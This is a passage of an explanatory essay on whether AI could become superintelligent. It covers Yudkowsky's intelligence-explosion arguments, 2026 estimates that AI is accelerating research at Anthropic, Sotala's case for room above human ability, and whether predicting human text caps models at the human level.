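Finally, Benthall's argument is about how fast intelligence grows, but Bostrom defines superintelligence only by the level reached. A system that improved slowly for a century could still become far more intelligent than humans, though people would have more time to respond.

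### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. For AI, the equivalent number would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

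| Outcome | Return on each improvement | Reasoning behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Easy discoveries run out, and exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy already grows roughly exponentially, and AI gradually adds to its workforce |
| Explosion | Well above 1 | AI can reinvest in bigger, faster and better-designed minds, while human brains have stayed much the same |

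Self-improvement could produce large gains even if each improvement were smaller than the last. If each one made possible another 90% as large, the total gain would be ten times the first.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, but some of the historical examples he lists support other outcomes. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in rating. But human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans can do far more than four times as much. Intel's spending on chip research grew exponentially, but the number of transistors on its chips grew faster. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no single law of returns, and that researchers should model the causes of each curve instead of choosing the curve they prefer.

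Yudkowsky applies this to the growth of computing power. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't expect infinite speed, because physical limits would prevent it. He does think the example shows that research should speed up when researchers can use their results to make themselves faster. But the calculation assumes that chip factories and experiments speed up along with the researchers.

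### AI that speeds up AI research

The best current evidence about these returns comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The same calculation gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

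*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

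Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for these claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate is evidence against a fizzle at the current level of AI, but it doesn't refute Benthall. Anthropic's systems worked with human researchers and ran on hardware from outside, so they weren't improving themselves autonomously. It's also impossible to tell constant from rising recalcitrance with a short record, since the two curves in the example barely differ at first.

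In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of computing power. He divides this feedback loop into stages.

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work leads to more total research effort, unless the extra workers have to wait for computers to run their experiments.
3. More research effort leads to more capable AI.

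Weakness at any stage can stop the acceleration. Suppose a 10% gain in capability produced 30% more research work, but a shortage of computers meant that this increased total research effort by only 8%. If that led to a further 5% gain in capability, each round would add half as much as the last. Davidson now thinks the link between capability and research work is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling of pace also persuades him that computing power isn't yet a severe bottleneck, though it could become one. He considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

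Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts more sharply. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably do so in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition. This is a large change to base mainly on one partly redacted report about one company. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so large revisions toward earlier dates were to be expected.

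Progress has been uneven across tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, and has reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

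Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar pattern. The three measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The claim about inputs would lead us to expect this, because a system can get thousands of results a day from a proof checker, whereas it might take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good one. Epoch AI also points out that developers targeted mathematics and programming, so the pattern may partly reflect their priorities.

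### Room above human ability

Sotala responds to critics who say that intelligence beyond a certain point is of little use because the world is hard to predict. He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

Sotala's evidence starts with human expertise, which he treats largely as an ability to predict. In one case from the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because the fire was hotter and quieter than he expected. The floor then collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Experts develop expectations like these through practice with clear feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. An AI system would need good feedback too, though it could study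 far more cases than a person.

Sotala also argues from the results of superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. After the first year, they had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants (lower is better). Their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than the others' forecasts of events 100 days away. Most people were therefore well short of the limit on prediction, and superforecasters got closer to it without special expertise on most of the questions. Sotala suggests that an AI system could go further by considering more causes at once. According to Klein, human mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps.

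This is good evidence that it is possible to predict better than the average person, but weaker evidence that it is possible to predict better than the best forecasters. By 2026, AI systems with far more memory than any person had only roughly matched superforecasters, so it is unclear how much further either could improve.

To show that intelligence keeps paying off at the top of the human range, Sotala cites a 50-year study of exceptionally talented young people.

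| Group | Earned a doctorate | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 32% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in ability | Not given | 19% |

Nothing in these figures suggests that the returns stop, but they can't show what happens beyond the human range. They also partly reflect competition, since a patent goes to whoever is first, and a small advantage may be enough to win it.

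Sotala's best argument is that biology limits human intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more of it would be. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the brain uses a great deal of energy, and neurons are slow and somewhat unreliable. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out exactly where these constraints stopped it from evolving further. But this doesn't show how much room for improvement over humans there is on any particular question, and on some, such as how to play tic-tac-toe, there is almost none.

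Sotala expects a superintelligence to adapt as it goes rather than plan for every contingency in advance. He compares it to an expert game player, who can't calculate the whole game from the first move but keeps adapting better than a novice does.

### Speed, memory and copies

Besides speed and quality superintelligence, Bostrom describes collective superintelligence, which Sotala summarises as many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system.

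Under Bostrom's definition, a machine would be superintelligent if it greatly outperformed humans in virtually all domains, even if its only advantages were speed, memory and numbers. Some critics argue that machines will gain only these advantages, and that they make ordinary intelligence better equipped without making it superior.

Saying that a person could do the same with enough time also means little. Someone with a pencil could in principle work through every calculation in a language model. One token from a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion calculations, or about 44,000 years at ten seconds each. The person wouldn't need to understand the text, because the skill would be in the algorithm they were following.

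Each advantage helps with some predictions more than others. Copies can divide up a large investigation, but they tend to have the same faults. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging forecasts from any number of copies can reduce the average squared error by at most 20%. With a correlation of 0.3, the maximum reduction is 70%. A varied group of people may therefore gain more from pooling its forecasts than a million copies of one system.

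Faster thinking helps least when a project has to wait for events in the world. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast, unless the researchers also found a way to do fewer or shorter experiments.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five such constraints: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems (including chaos), human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The need for data and intrinsic complexity limit what any mind can predict. Human constraints mainly limit steering, since a mind could know that a drug works and still have to wait for permission to sell it.

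Amodei still thinks superhuman AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, partly because an intelligent system can find ways around some limits. For example, it might design an experiment that gives more information, or replace an animal test with one done in a dish.

### Whether predicting human text limits AI to the human level

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this doesn't limit them to the writers' level of intelligence, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

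One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the hash is quick, but with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its original text, or plaintext. The person who made the list chose each plaintext and then computed its hash, but a model reading the page sees the hash first and has to predict the plaintext.

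If the plaintext is one of a million equally likely phrases, a model that can only guess will score about 20 bits. A model that hashes all the phrases and finds the match will score almost zero. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely phrases, no feasible computer could check them all, even though almost certainly only the right one would match a long enough hash.

Ordinary text contains similar problems. To predict a paper's results section, a model has to work out from the earlier sections what the scientist learned by doing the experiment. Predicting which mistake a person will make requires understanding how he thinks, even though he can make it without effort. The best possible score at predicting human text is therefore far beyond what any human could achieve, so training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level.

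Training won't necessarily get a model there. Commenters on the post objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a system with limited computing power will learn. In the hash example, the function is designed so that nobody can reverse it, and rewarding a model for reversing it doesn't help if the model can't make any progress towards doing so.

Yudkowsky also claims that predicting text is harder than being a human. Critics replied that being a human has no upper limit either, since someone could always predict what they see a little better or achieve more of their goals. The comparison makes sense only if we specify how well each task must be done. Predicting text is harder than living as a typical person if the predictions must be almost perfect, but not if they can be bad. In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading of his claim, that human ability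 isn't enough to predict text perfectly.

Another objection is about inputs. Blake, a forum user, doubts that text contains enough information to reconstruct the complicated thoughts behind it. Some of that information is certainly missing, and no algorithm could recover it. But a model doesn't need to reconstruct a thought completely to predict the next word better than a person could. It is also trained on text from millions of writers, so it may learn patterns that none of them knew about.

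Even a superhuman predictor might produce only human-level text. Suppose 70% of students answer each of ten questions correctly, and the rest make various mistakes. A perfect predictor of students' answers would assign the correct answer a 70% probability on each question. If it picked answers at random according to those probabilities, it would average seven out of ten, like the students. If it always picked the most likely answer, it would get all ten right, but it would repeat any misconception that most students shared.

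In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a text predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. He added that the scoring rule doesn't determine how the predictor would do its most useful thinking. It might work out the answer to a question itself and then predict what a person would write, or it might reach the answer only by predicting how a person would reason. In the second case, it could be hard to get better answers from it than people give.

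Developers also reward models for correct answers, whether or not any person could have produced them, and models trained this way have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Training on human writing therefore doesn't limit models to human-level mathematics, although it remains unclear how good at mathematics they would have become through text prediction alone.
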